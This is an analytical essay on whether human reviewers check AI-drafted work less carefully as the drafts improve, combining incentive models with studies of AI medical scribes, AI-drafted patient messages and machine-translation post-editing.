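Judging the reviewer on a large batch of drafts can postpone the problem. At an error rate of 1%, a thousand drafts contain about ten errors. A reviewer who catches half leaves five and one who reads nothing leaves ten, a large enough difference to base a bonus on. At 0.01%, the batch will probably contain no errors, and then the two reviewers will have identical records. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors, since the employer can decide how common those are.

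### Speed targets

Employers usually know how many drafts a reviewer has approved, and how quickly, long before they know which ones were wrong. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, as here, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. The employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to tie pay closely to the parts it can measure.

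Suppose a clinic paid doctors one unit for each note they approved. In an hour, a doctor could skim 60 drafts or check 15 carefully, so skimming would pay four times as much. The clinic could fine the doctor for each wrong note, but skimming would still earn money on average unless the fine was at least 1/*p* units, where *p* is the chance that a skimmed note is wrong. That is the pay for 10 notes when *p* is 10%, and for 100 notes when *p* is 1%, which is more than the doctor could earn in the hour. If only one in ten wrong notes was discovered, the fine would have to be ten times larger. Content moderators with quotas and translators paid by the word face a similar choice.

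A target for time saved has a similar effect on a salaried doctor. In the example at the start of this section, the careful check took the doctor three minutes. If the clinic adds a bonus for time saved, and the doctor values the bonus as much as the time itself, doing the check means giving up the equivalent of six minutes. The doctor now stops checking carefully when *p* falls below 10% instead of 5%. Checking can decline without such a target, because the doctor's own time is valuable, but the target makes the decline start sooner.

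*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) links this problem to Campbell's Law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The minutes a doctor saves with a tool may be a fair guide to its usefulness while nobody is trying to increase them, but once they affect a bonus, they also reflect how willing the doctor is to skim.

Rewarding independent work can also go wrong. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with advice from an AI. They could accept its answer or work out their own. Holstein and colleagues calculate that a rational person will accept the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is higher by more than:

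cost of effort/(reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

One group earned six pence for each right answer. If working out an answer takes effort worth a penny and mistakes carry no penalty, a person in this group should accept the AI's answer even when their own answer would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right.

A second group earned three pence for a right answer and three more if they had worked it out themselves. Some of them pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. A third group also earned three pence for a right answer, but the bonus for independent work was six pence and applied only to images where the AI had low confidence. This reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. The maximum payout was the same in all three groups, so the improvement came from directing effort where it was useful. It depended on the AI's confidence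 being a good guide to its errors, which may not be the case with a fluent draft.

### When a better AI lowers joint performance

In the examples so far, a better AI can lead to worse work because the reviewer bears only part of the harm. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give another reason, which is that the worker may overrate the AI. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among projects. Each project takes a set-up time *t*₀, after which the AI makes an attempt and the worker spends *t* hours checking and correcting it. The project succeeds with probability 1 − *p*e^(−*t*), and the worker chooses *t* to maximise the number of successes per hour:

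(1 − *p*e^(−*t*))/(*t* + *t*₀)

The table shows this calculation for a set-up time of one hour. In the row without AI, *t* is the time the worker spends doing the project.

| | *t*, in hours | Projects per 100 hours | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 | 46.6 | 31.8 | 14.8 |
| AI right 30% of the time | 0.60 | 62.6 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| AI right 50% of the time | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
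| AI right 30% of the time, but the worker believes 50% | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

In the scaling paradox, a worker who overrates the AI stops checking too soon and completes fewer successful projects than a person working alone. Qi and Wang prove that if workers overrate the AI by enough, a more capable AI reduces successes over some range. Workers who underrate it check too much, but they still achieve more as it improves.

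In this model, a better AI always increases the number of successes when the worker's beliefs are accurate. But the model counts a failure only as wasted time. In the second and third rows, failures rise both in number and as a share of projects, even though the worker's beliefs are accurate. If each failure did as much harm as a success did good, the worker would do the most net good without AI and none with the AI that is right half the time. Further improvement in the AI would eventually solve the problem. An AI that was right 90% of the time would produce 90 successes and 10 failures with no checking.

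Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model how employers respond when careful work becomes expensive to reward. Careful work always produces good output, while minimal effort produces it with probability *q*. An employer who sees only the output and cannot fine the worker must pay at least this much for good output to make careful work worthwhile:

(cost of careful work − cost of minimal effort)/(1 − *q*)

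Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the effort of minimal work more than that of careful work. Suppose a worker needs 10 units of pay to make up for the effort of careful work and 6 for minimal work, which succeeds 80% of the time. To get careful work, the employer has to pay 20 for good output. If good output is worth 50, the employer keeps 30 and the worker is left with 10 after subtracting the effort. AI then lowers the effort to 8 for careful work and 2 for minimal work, which raises the pay needed to get careful work to 30. If the worker could be left with 9 in another job, the employer now earns more by offering a flat wage of 11 and accepting minimal work. The employer keeps 29 on average and the worker is left with 9, so both are worse off even though AI made all the work easier.

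The employer would not choose to introduce such an AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that workers can adopt chatbots without permission. The result also depends on which kind of work AI makes easier. A tool that linked every sentence of a note to the recording might make careful checking easier by more than it did skimming, and the required pay would then fall.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people work less hard with a better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one were more alert and critical. This fits the theory that people check less when they gain less from it, but complacency would produce the same behavior.

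An employer may have reason not to want better AI if it weakens people's effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three responses to the contracting paradox that could be rational. An employer could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a related conclusion that the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues reached in 2020. They found that it can be better to leave a decision to a person even when the AI would decide better, because having the authority motivates the person to be attentive.

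### How much depends on the assumptions

These models mostly describe reviewers who care only about their own pay and effort. Many doctors check notes because they care about their patients, but this motive can also weaken as drafts improve. In the simple case above, suppose the reviewer gets satisfaction worth *m* from each error caught. Effort becomes (*R* + *m*)*p*, which still approaches zero as errors become rare. If the satisfaction comes from checking properly, even when there are no errors to find, effort becomes *Rp* + *m* and never falls below *m*. A doctor who never signs an unread note is therefore better protected against the paradox than one who reads to prevent harm. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that depends on whether the norm is to catch errors or to check every note properly.

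The impossibility results also depend on the employer being unable to take money away from the reviewer. If it can, the cost problem disappears. Suppose the employer pays 0.375 for every draft and deducts 50 for each error that gets through. At a *p* of 1%, the reviewer still chooses an effort of 0.5, the deductions average 0.25 per draft, and the remaining 0.125 exactly covers the effort. The employer can keep the same average cost at any error rate by increasing the deduction as *p* falls. But one deduction equals the pay for 133 drafts, and at a *p* of 0.1% it would equal the pay for 1,333. Few reviewers could afford that, and those who dislike risk would want higher pay.

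Legal liability can impose losses of this size. If a doctor had to bear the whole cost of every wrong note, the doctor's break-even point would be the same as society's, and checking would decline only as far as it should. But patients may never trace the harm to the note, and if they do, an insurer or employer may pay. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, study how the law should divide liability between the manufacturer of an AI system and its operator. Any share that falls on the manufacturer reduces the operator's financial reason to check.

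If an employer could observe careful checking, it could pay reviewers for it directly. In Fahn and colleagues' model, this removes the problem completely, and AI always raises profits. But the number of edits and the minutes spent reviewing are poor evidence of careful checking, so an employer who rewarded them might get unnecessary edits and slow reading.

Yin and colleagues assume the reviewer knows the error rate, *p*. A reviewer who thinks *p* is 10% when it is 1% will keep checking as if it were 10%, at no extra cost to the employer. This may not last, because a careful reviewer will notice how few errors there are. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, since a reviewer who overrates the AI and stops checking will rarely see the errors that would prove them wrong.

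Knowing which drafts are likely to be wrong is also more useful than knowing the average error rate. Suppose that 1% of all drafts contain an error, but the errors all fall within one tenth of the drafts, which the reviewer can recognise, such as notes of visits with an interpreter. The error rate among those drafts is 10%, so a reward of 5 for each correct draft is enough to sustain an effort of 0.5, and the rest need no checking. Wharton's summary likewise recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

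## Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

If doctors respond to incentives as these models assume, they are likely to check drafts less as scribes improve. Scribes are now common enough for researchers to look for this in clinics. So far researchers have mostly measured how much time doctors save and how much of each draft they keep. Neither measure shows how many errors remain in the signed notes.

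### From recording to signature

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes the workflow of Abridge, a scribe that more than 150 American health systems have adopted. The doctor starts a recording on a phone or laptop and talks to the patient as usual. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation. A language model then writes a structured note from the transcript and from earlier notes and diagnoses in the patient's record. Another model looks for statements that the transcript doesn't support and rewrites or removes them. The doctor sees the draft beside the transcript, with links between the two, and can edit the draft before signing it.

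The first check is automatic. In Abridge's own tests, it detected 97% of made-up statements. But it compares the note with the transcript, so it will miss a drug name that the speech recognition got wrong. In the company's tests, the speech recognition missed about 3% of medical terms. The check also looks only for unsupported statements, so it won't detect omissions.

The doctor's reading is the main chance to catch the remaining errors. Colleagues may read the note after the doctor signs it, although most of them weren't at the visit. An auditor could compare the note with the recording, but the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days.

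Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, studied a scribe called Tandem at a large Swedish healthcare provider. Clinicians there cannot transfer a note to the record until a mandatory review period has passed, which gives them time to read the note but doesn't make them read it. Managers can also monitor how often clinicians edit the notes.

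### Minutes saved

In April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* in *JAMA*. They compared 1,809 clinicians who gained access to an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five American academic health systems. They measured how each group's working time changed and attributed the difference between the two changes to the scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes (about 3%) in the electronic record system and 16.0 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation. Their time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly, and they saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

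Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, calls these savings "daily", which is right only for a clinician with eight hours of appointments that day. If that clinician sees a patient every half hour, the saving on documentation is one minute per visit. Spending an extra minute checking each note would cancel it.

That average includes many visits without a scribe. Clinicians who used one in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time. Mass General Brigham reports that these clinicians made up 32% of adopters, but the researchers had no usage data for a quarter of adopters. Among adopters with usage data, the share was 43%.

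Rotenstein and colleagues measured time using the record system's logs. The logs include time clinicians spend checking notes inside the system, but may not include time spent checking them in a scribe's separate app. The logs also don't separate checking from writing, so part of the time saved could come from clinicians checking notes less thoroughly.

At four of the five sites, eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who volunteered may have had more to gain. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a two-month trial in the journal *NEJM AI*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes or to none. Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5%, and those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups used their scribe in only about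 30% of visits, so the saving per drafted note may have been larger. Doctors in both groups reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" on average, or close to it, but they may have missed others.

Saving time on documentation doesn't always shorten the visit. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a primary care simulation in which documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But encounters with a scribe were not significantly shorter once the researchers included the time spent reviewing and editing the draft.

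The Swedish study shows how hard it is to measure the time spent checking a draft. Sanmark and colleagues surveyed 177 established users, who estimated that a note took 6.69 minutes before the scribe and 4.72 minutes with it. The software recorded a median editing time of 93 seconds per edited note, but it counted only the time between the first change and the last. If a doctor reads a draft for two minutes and then corrects one word, the software records almost no editing time.

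### How much of the draft doctors keep

Aslim and colleagues presented their study at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in July 2026. It covers 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital network that gave them access to Abridge at different times between May 2024 and November 2025. More than half produced their first AI-drafted note within a month of getting access, and almost all did within 14 months. Physicians averaged about 20 drafted notes in the first month and nearly 80 a month after a year.

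Physicians left about 80 to 90% of the AI's text unchanged in the notes they kept. Aslim and colleagues treat this acceptance rate as "a proxy for documentation efficiency". It is a reasonable proxy for how little typing a doctor does, but the researchers did not measure errors in the drafts or the signed notes.

They also report that access to the scribe raised physicians' output by 21%, measured in work relative value units, which American health systems use to value doctors' services and often to calculate their bonuses. But the reported gain of about 35 units a month, on an earlier average of 226.8, is an increase of 15%.

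Part of the gain came from five or six extra visits a month, and part from billing more visits as complex. Aslim and colleagues argue that scribes record visits more completely, so doctors can now bill for care they had always given. This is plausible, but a note describing an examination the doctor never performed could also raise the bill. Comparing a sample of notes with their recordings would help separate the two explanations. The bonuses also give doctors a reason to use the time they save for more visits instead of checking the notes.

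The acceptance rate leaves out discarded drafts, so it doesn't fall when a doctor throws out a bad draft, the most drastic correction a doctor can make. Aslim and colleagues write that physicians retained the AI's note in 29% of sessions. If so, and if the discarded drafts were about as long as the others, only about a quarter of the text the scribe produced reached the record unchanged. However, their table of summary statistics defines the 29% as the share of physician-months in which a physician retained a note. Even on that definition, physicians used the scribe in 71% of months and kept a note in only 29%.

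It is also unclear whether acceptance changed over time. Aslim and colleagues describe it as "broadly stable" after an initial jump to 80–85%. But in their analysis of experience, acceptance is 4.0 percentage points higher in months two to five than in a physician's first month, and 10.8 points higher in months six to twelve. For primary care doctors, the increase by months six to twelve is 30.5 points, which is impossible because it would take a rate that starts above 80% past 100%.

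A likely explanation is that the analysis includes months before physicians had the scribe. It uses 27,639 observations, but only about 10,000 in the summary statistics are from after physicians gained access. Acceptance was zero in the earlier months because there was no AI text to accept. Including those zeros in the starting point would make acceptance appear to rise with experience even if it had stayed level from the first drafted note.

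Aslim and colleagues take the rise as real and interpret it favourably. They suggest that physicians learn to structure their conversations for the scribe and come to treat it as a "collaborative partner". They also write that experienced physicians rate the notes more favourably, but the relevant column reports a rise of 3.6 percentage points in how often physicians rated a note at all, not in the scores they gave.

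If acceptance did rise, physicians may have learned to say their findings aloud, which would produce better drafts, or learned which visits suit the scribe. Aslim and colleagues mention both possibilities, but not that physicians may have started to read the drafts less carefully. Software updates are a less likely explanation, because the analysis adjusts for the calendar month, which should remove any improvement that reached everyone at once.

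### A pilot that counted errors and edits

The University of California, Davis, tried to measure errors and edits before introducing an AI scribe widely. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), they filled in a short form about errors in 356 of the drafts. They rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, where 4 and 5 meant a serious or imminent risk.

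| Kind of error | Meaning | Drafts affected | Drafts with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor would have included it | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | The AI made it up | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | Someone said it, but the draft has it wrong or credits the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | It could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About a third of the drafts had at least one error that the physician considered more than negligible, and 5.3% had one that posed a serious risk. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

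These error figures are probably too low. The physicians judged drafts of their own visits from memory, usually within a few hours, so they could report only the errors they noticed. They also answered a question about each kind of error. Doctors signing notes between appointments don't have those questions to prompt them, so they may notice fewer errors.

The scribe's vendor supplied the data on edits. Across 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The amount of editing varied widely between physicians, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another changing 69.3%.

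Taylor and colleagues did not link the errors to the edits, so the share of errors that doctors caught is unknown. If the 143 unedited notes had serious errors as often as the assessed drafts did, about eight notes with serious errors went into patients' records unedited. The true number may be smaller, because doctors are more likely to leave a note alone when it is correct.

Edits in the pilot were a poor guide to errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong in any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data. They presumably wanted a different kind of note. The pilot included only three such specialists, so this may reflect personal taste more than the needs of the specialty.

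### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. Reviewing these drafts differs from signing a visit note because the doctor may not have spoken to the patient recently, and the draft may contain medical advice instead of a record of a conversation.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 of these drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

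At least 65% of the doctors missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft without edits, and only one doctor corrected all four. Since 22% of the drafts were wrong, at least 14% of the messages the doctors sent still contained an error.

Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft. If at least 65% missed each error and at most 45% left the draft unedited, then at least 20% edited the draft but still sent it with the error.

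Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. But 22% of the drafts contained errors, far more than the 2% to 5% typical of experiments on the rare-target effect, so rarity can't explain much of the result. The doctors may simply have found the errors hard to spot. Only five of the 20 flagged the draft about the child, and some might have made the same mistake if they had written the reply themselves. The doctors also knew that no real patient would read their answers.

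In real clinics, the drafts often seem to have been too poor for doctors to become complacent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing them might offset that gain.

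Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers developed a tool that compares AI replies with real ones, and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the replies themselves. Doctors who lose time this way can recover it by ignoring the drafts or by editing them less before sending, but editing less lets more of the AI's errors reach patients.

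### What doctors change, and whether it helps

Other evidence suggests that most doctors do edit their scribe's drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of Abridge drafts with the final versions at the University of California, Irvine. The study counted everyday medical terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical ones, such as "hypertension". Editing reduced both counts by more than a quarter. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, only four routinely left these counts unchanged.

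This is compatible with a high acceptance rate, because a doctor can keep 85% of the drafted text and still change something in nearly every note. But word counts are a poor measure of accuracy, because correcting a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams leaves the count unchanged and shortening a rambling history changes it a great deal.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They sorted the edits into 713 units, each of which could involve several kinds of change. Tests, procedures and other orders were involved in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%. Only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty. In one example, the draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump", and the clinician corrected it to 500 milligrams.

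So these clinicians changed clinical content as well as wording. However, Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that someone had edited, which leaves out doctors who signed without changing anything. An edit to clinical content also isn't necessarily a correction, because doctors often add details that nobody said aloud, such as the type of epilepsy.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them frequent users of the AI scribe, about why they edited its drafts (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Several described errors that only someone who had been in the room could recognise. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another included chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which a nurse had come in to discuss during the visit.

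The clinicians also edited for billing and legal protection. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" in case a diagnosis that seemed unlikely turned out to be right. A neurosurgeon made sure notes recorded earlier physical therapy, because insurers may refuse to pay for an operation without it. Such concerns give doctors a personal stake in reading the draft, but they may also draw attention to the parts that affect payment or lawsuits, when a dangerous error could be elsewhere.

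Editing doesn't always improve a draft. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that does more than a scribe. In 60 simulated cases, it interviewed actors by text, then drafted a note with a diagnosis and treatment plan, along with a message to the patient. Primary care doctors who had not taken part in the interviews reviewed and edited the drafts. They consistently corrected details the AI had made up. But when independent physicians compared the edited and unedited versions, they found no statistically significant improvement in measures of care quality. Edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%.

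The formula for the remaining error rate assumes that reviewers never introduce errors, which isn't true here. A reviewer who catches most of the AI's errors can still leave the work no better overall by adding new ones. The AI's diagnoses were already good, so there was little to improve. When the same doctors edited drafts by human clinicians, whose diagnoses were worse, the diagnoses generally improved.

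Vedadi and colleagues warn that the reviewing doctors had no special training in the task and may have wanted different things from a note than the independent raters did. The doctors also had to judge cases from a transcript. A doctor checking a scribe's draft has met the patient, so they should find it easier to correct the draft without making it worse.

### Acceptance and catch rates over time

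A decline in checking should be visible in the same doctors over time. Sanmark and colleagues compared clinicians' first two months with the Tandem scribe to the months that followed. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first period and 84.5 in the second, and the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%. Neither measure shows clinicians becoming more complacent.

Some of the researchers behind the Swedish figures work for the company that makes the scribe, although the one who ran the statistics does not. The total counts imply that 37% of notes had no edits, which does not match the shares for the two periods, so those shares must come from a different set of notes or contain a mistake. The researchers also could not tell whether the clinician had accepted an unedited note as it was, corrected it later in the record system, or abandoned it and written another.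 The figures would therefore stay the same if clinicians stopped making those later corrections.

The American and Swedish studies show that doctors keep most of the text in the drafts they use, and that many drafts reach the record with few or no changes. But the studies don't establish that acceptance rises with experience. In the Swedish data, the amount of editing stays flat as doctors gain experience, and the increase in Aslim and colleagues' analysis may come from how they set up the comparison.

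Even a reliable trend in acceptance would be a poor measure of the catch rate. Suppose a doctor signs 80 AI-drafted notes a month and, as in the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, or about four a month. With a catch rate of 80%, the doctor would miss about one of these a month, compared with more than three at 20%. Correcting a dose changes only one word in a 400-word note, so the doctor's acceptance rate would be almost the same in both cases.

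None of these studies measured the catch rate for the same doctors at two points in time. Biro and colleagues measured it once, in a simulation. Hospitals already have most of what they would need to measure it with real notes. The Irvine hospital stores both the draft and the final version, and an auditor with access to the recording could find the errors in a draft and see which ones the doctor corrected.

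Serious errors are uncommon, which makes a fall in the catch rate hard to detect. At the Davis rate, a thousand drafts would contain about 53. Auditing a thousand drafts from doctors' first month with a scribe and another thousand from their twelfth would probably reveal a fall from 80% to 60%, but could easily miss a fall from 80% to 70%. A hospital would also have to start the audit soon after it introduced the scribe, because recordings may last only 30 days.

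## Correcting machine translation

Translators were correcting machine drafts long before doctors had AI scribes, and the drafts have improved a great deal in that time. Researchers have also counted the errors left in the finished text more often in translation than in scribing, so the translation research shows more directly what happens to human checking as drafts get better.

Correcting machine translation is called post-editing. In full post-editing, translators aim for a text as good as a human translation. In light post-editing, they only have to get the meaning and grammar right. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, told students doing light post-editing to keep as much of the draft as possible, check for missing or added information, and restructure a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. A light post-editor who leaves an awkward sentence alone is following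 instructions, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that they skipped the review.

### Measuring the effort

Researchers measure the time a translator spends, the changes they make and, less directly, how hard they have to think. The usual measure of changes is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that would turn the draft into the final text. One common version counts words added, removed, replaced or moved:

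edit distance = fewest word changes ÷ number of words in the final text

A translator who changes two words in a 20-word sentence has an edit distance of 10%. Other versions count characters.

To estimate mental effort, researchers ask translators how hard the task felt, look for pauses in their keystroke logs, or track their eye movements. A long pause may mean that the translator is comparing the draft with the original, or that they have taken a break.

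Edit distance depends on the translator as well as the draft. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports an average edit distance of 8% for a group of translators correcting specialised texts, and an average more than ten percentage points higher for a group of language-technology experts. The study takes the low scores as a sign of good drafts and suggests that the translators were more used to post-editing guidelines. Edit distance also counts unnecessary changes. Koponen and Salmi classed 34% of the edits by five of their students as unnecessary.

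A low edit distance can also mean that the translator did not finish the job. In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* (2017), Picinini and Ueffing examined about 15,000 words of eBay product descriptions that one person had post-edited into Portuguese. They plotted the average edit distance over every 30 passages and found two stretches with unusually little editing. Reading the text confirmed that the translator had left the work incomplete in one of them. They excluded such passages to count only the machine's errors that the translator had considered and accepted, and still found about 18 such errors per thousand words.

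### From statistical to neural drafts

The eBay drafts came from a statistical system, which chooses words and phrases based on how often they appear in existing translations. In 2016 Google launched a system that used a neural network instead. Neural systems write more fluently and make mistakes that look more like a person's.

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared the two kinds of draft. In a 2014 study, 43 Japanese university students had post-edited Google's statistical translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada later gave 28 similar students Google's neural translation of the same passage. Both groups did full post-editing. The table counts only major errors, and the last three rows are averages per student.

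| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Errors left | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |

The students with the neural draft produced a better final text, with fewer than half as many major errors, although they corrected a smaller share of the errors in their draft. That share is the catch rate, counted here per error instead of per draft.

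The number of errors the students removed fell from 24.1 to 6.8, and nearly all of that fall came from the better draft. If the second group had corrected 77.7% of the ten errors in its draft, it would have removed 7.8 and left 2.2. Its lower catch rate therefore accounts for only one of the 17.3 fewer corrections, but it left about 3.2 major errors in the final text instead of 2.2. Reviewers can make far fewer corrections without becoming less careful, and a better draft can improve the final text even if they do.

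Yamada attributes the lower catch rate to the kind of error in neural drafts. The students did not rate the neural draft as easier to post-edit than the statistical one. On average, they put the effort at 79% of translating from scratch for the neural draft and 75% for the statistical draft, a difference that was not statistically significant. They changed less text in the neural draft, though, so each change may have taken more thought. They also changed less than students in one of Yamada's earlier studies did when revising their own first drafts.

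Yamada compares different students in different years, and the second catch rate depends on just ten errors in one passage. If one of the ten was too hard for anyone to spot, and the students caught the other nine at the old rate, the overall rate would be 70%. Yamada's result is therefore good evidence that better drafts led to better final texts, but weak evidence that students checked less carefully.

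### Better systems and professional translators

In a larger experiment with professionals, output from better systems needed less editing but did not necessarily save time. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), 15 professionals post-edited English documents translated into Czech by 13 neural systems of varying quality. The documents included news, a lease and an audit report. For comparison, some documents came untranslated and others came with a human translation. A second group of 17 professionals then reviewed the results.

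Zouhar and colleagues rated the systems with BLEU, a score based on how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. The systems scored between 25 and 38. Translators made fewer changes to drafts from higher-scoring systems, but the time they took followed no clear pattern. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 more seconds per word across all the systems, but with 0.51 fewer among the best eight. Zouhar and colleagues warn against reading either figure as the effect of a better system, because the measured times were noisy and the result depended on which systems they included. Post-editing drafts from six of the 13 systems took longer per word than translating from scratch.

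Final quality did not follow the systems' scores in a simple way either. The reviewers marked errors and rated their severity, and the average rating was not significantly related to BLEU. However, the texts with the lowest average severity began as drafts from one of the highest-scoring systems, which was the only one of the team's own systems that translated whole documents instead of separate sentences. Most of the systems had similar scores, so the experiment is better evidence about small improvements than about a change as large as the one Yamada studied.

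Zouhar and colleagues also mixed two kinds of unedited text into the reviewers' work: the raw output of that document-level system and an existing human translation. They expected reviewers to change the raw output much more than text a professional had already corrected. In the table, a similarity of 1 would mean the reviewers changed nothing. Each error was rated from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical), and the severity figure is the average of each sentence's total.

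| Text given to reviewers | Similarity after review | Error severity | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the document-level system | 0.92 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| The same system's output after post-editing | 0.95 | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Average over the experiment | 0.93 | 0.51 | 3.4 |
| Human translation, not post-edited | 0.87 | 0.59 | 5.3 |

The reviewers changed the raw machine translation about as much as they changed the average text. In Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, Tamchyna calls this "quite striking" and suspects that the reviewers expected the translations to be correct already. This would be a form of complacency, although the reviewers would be trusting a colleague's work as well as a machine's.

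The explanation is plausible, but other results complicate it. The instructions warned reviewers that some text might be unedited machine output. Reviewers also spent longer on the raw output than on the corrected text and marked more serious errors in it, so they noticed at least some of its faults. As with doctors' edits to scribe notes, the number of changes did not track the errors. Reviewers changed the human translation most, although its errors were less severe than those in the raw output.

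Tamchyna asks whether agencies could skip post-editing and send raw machine translations straight to a reviewer. The experiment doesn't show whether they could, because nobody assessed the texts again after the reviewers finished.

In a later experiment, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had professionals post-edit neural machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, such as wrong numbers and missing negations. Six translators had no help finding the errors and corrected 44% of them. All six removed an added piece of text and three restored a missing negation, but three of the four wrong acronyms were corrected by no one.

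Independent translators also assessed a sample of the passages before and after post-editing. Among translators working without help, post-editing reduced the average number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. The Italian translators changed only about 5% of the text, compared with 14% for the Dutch. With three people in each language, personal habits could explain the difference, but an agency judging these translators by edit distance would have wrongly rated the Dutch group as more thorough. Sarti and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much they improved the text, so working quickly isn't by itself a sign of poor checking.

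### Drafts from large language models

Professional translators now also correct drafts by large language models, which are not built only for translation. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight experienced English–Dutch translators on news and medical texts translated by a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each of eight texts contained two planted critical errors. In ordinary post-editing, the translators corrected 62.5% of these errors. Highlighting suspect passages raised the share to about 90%. Highlighting also raised the share in Sarti and colleagues' experiment.

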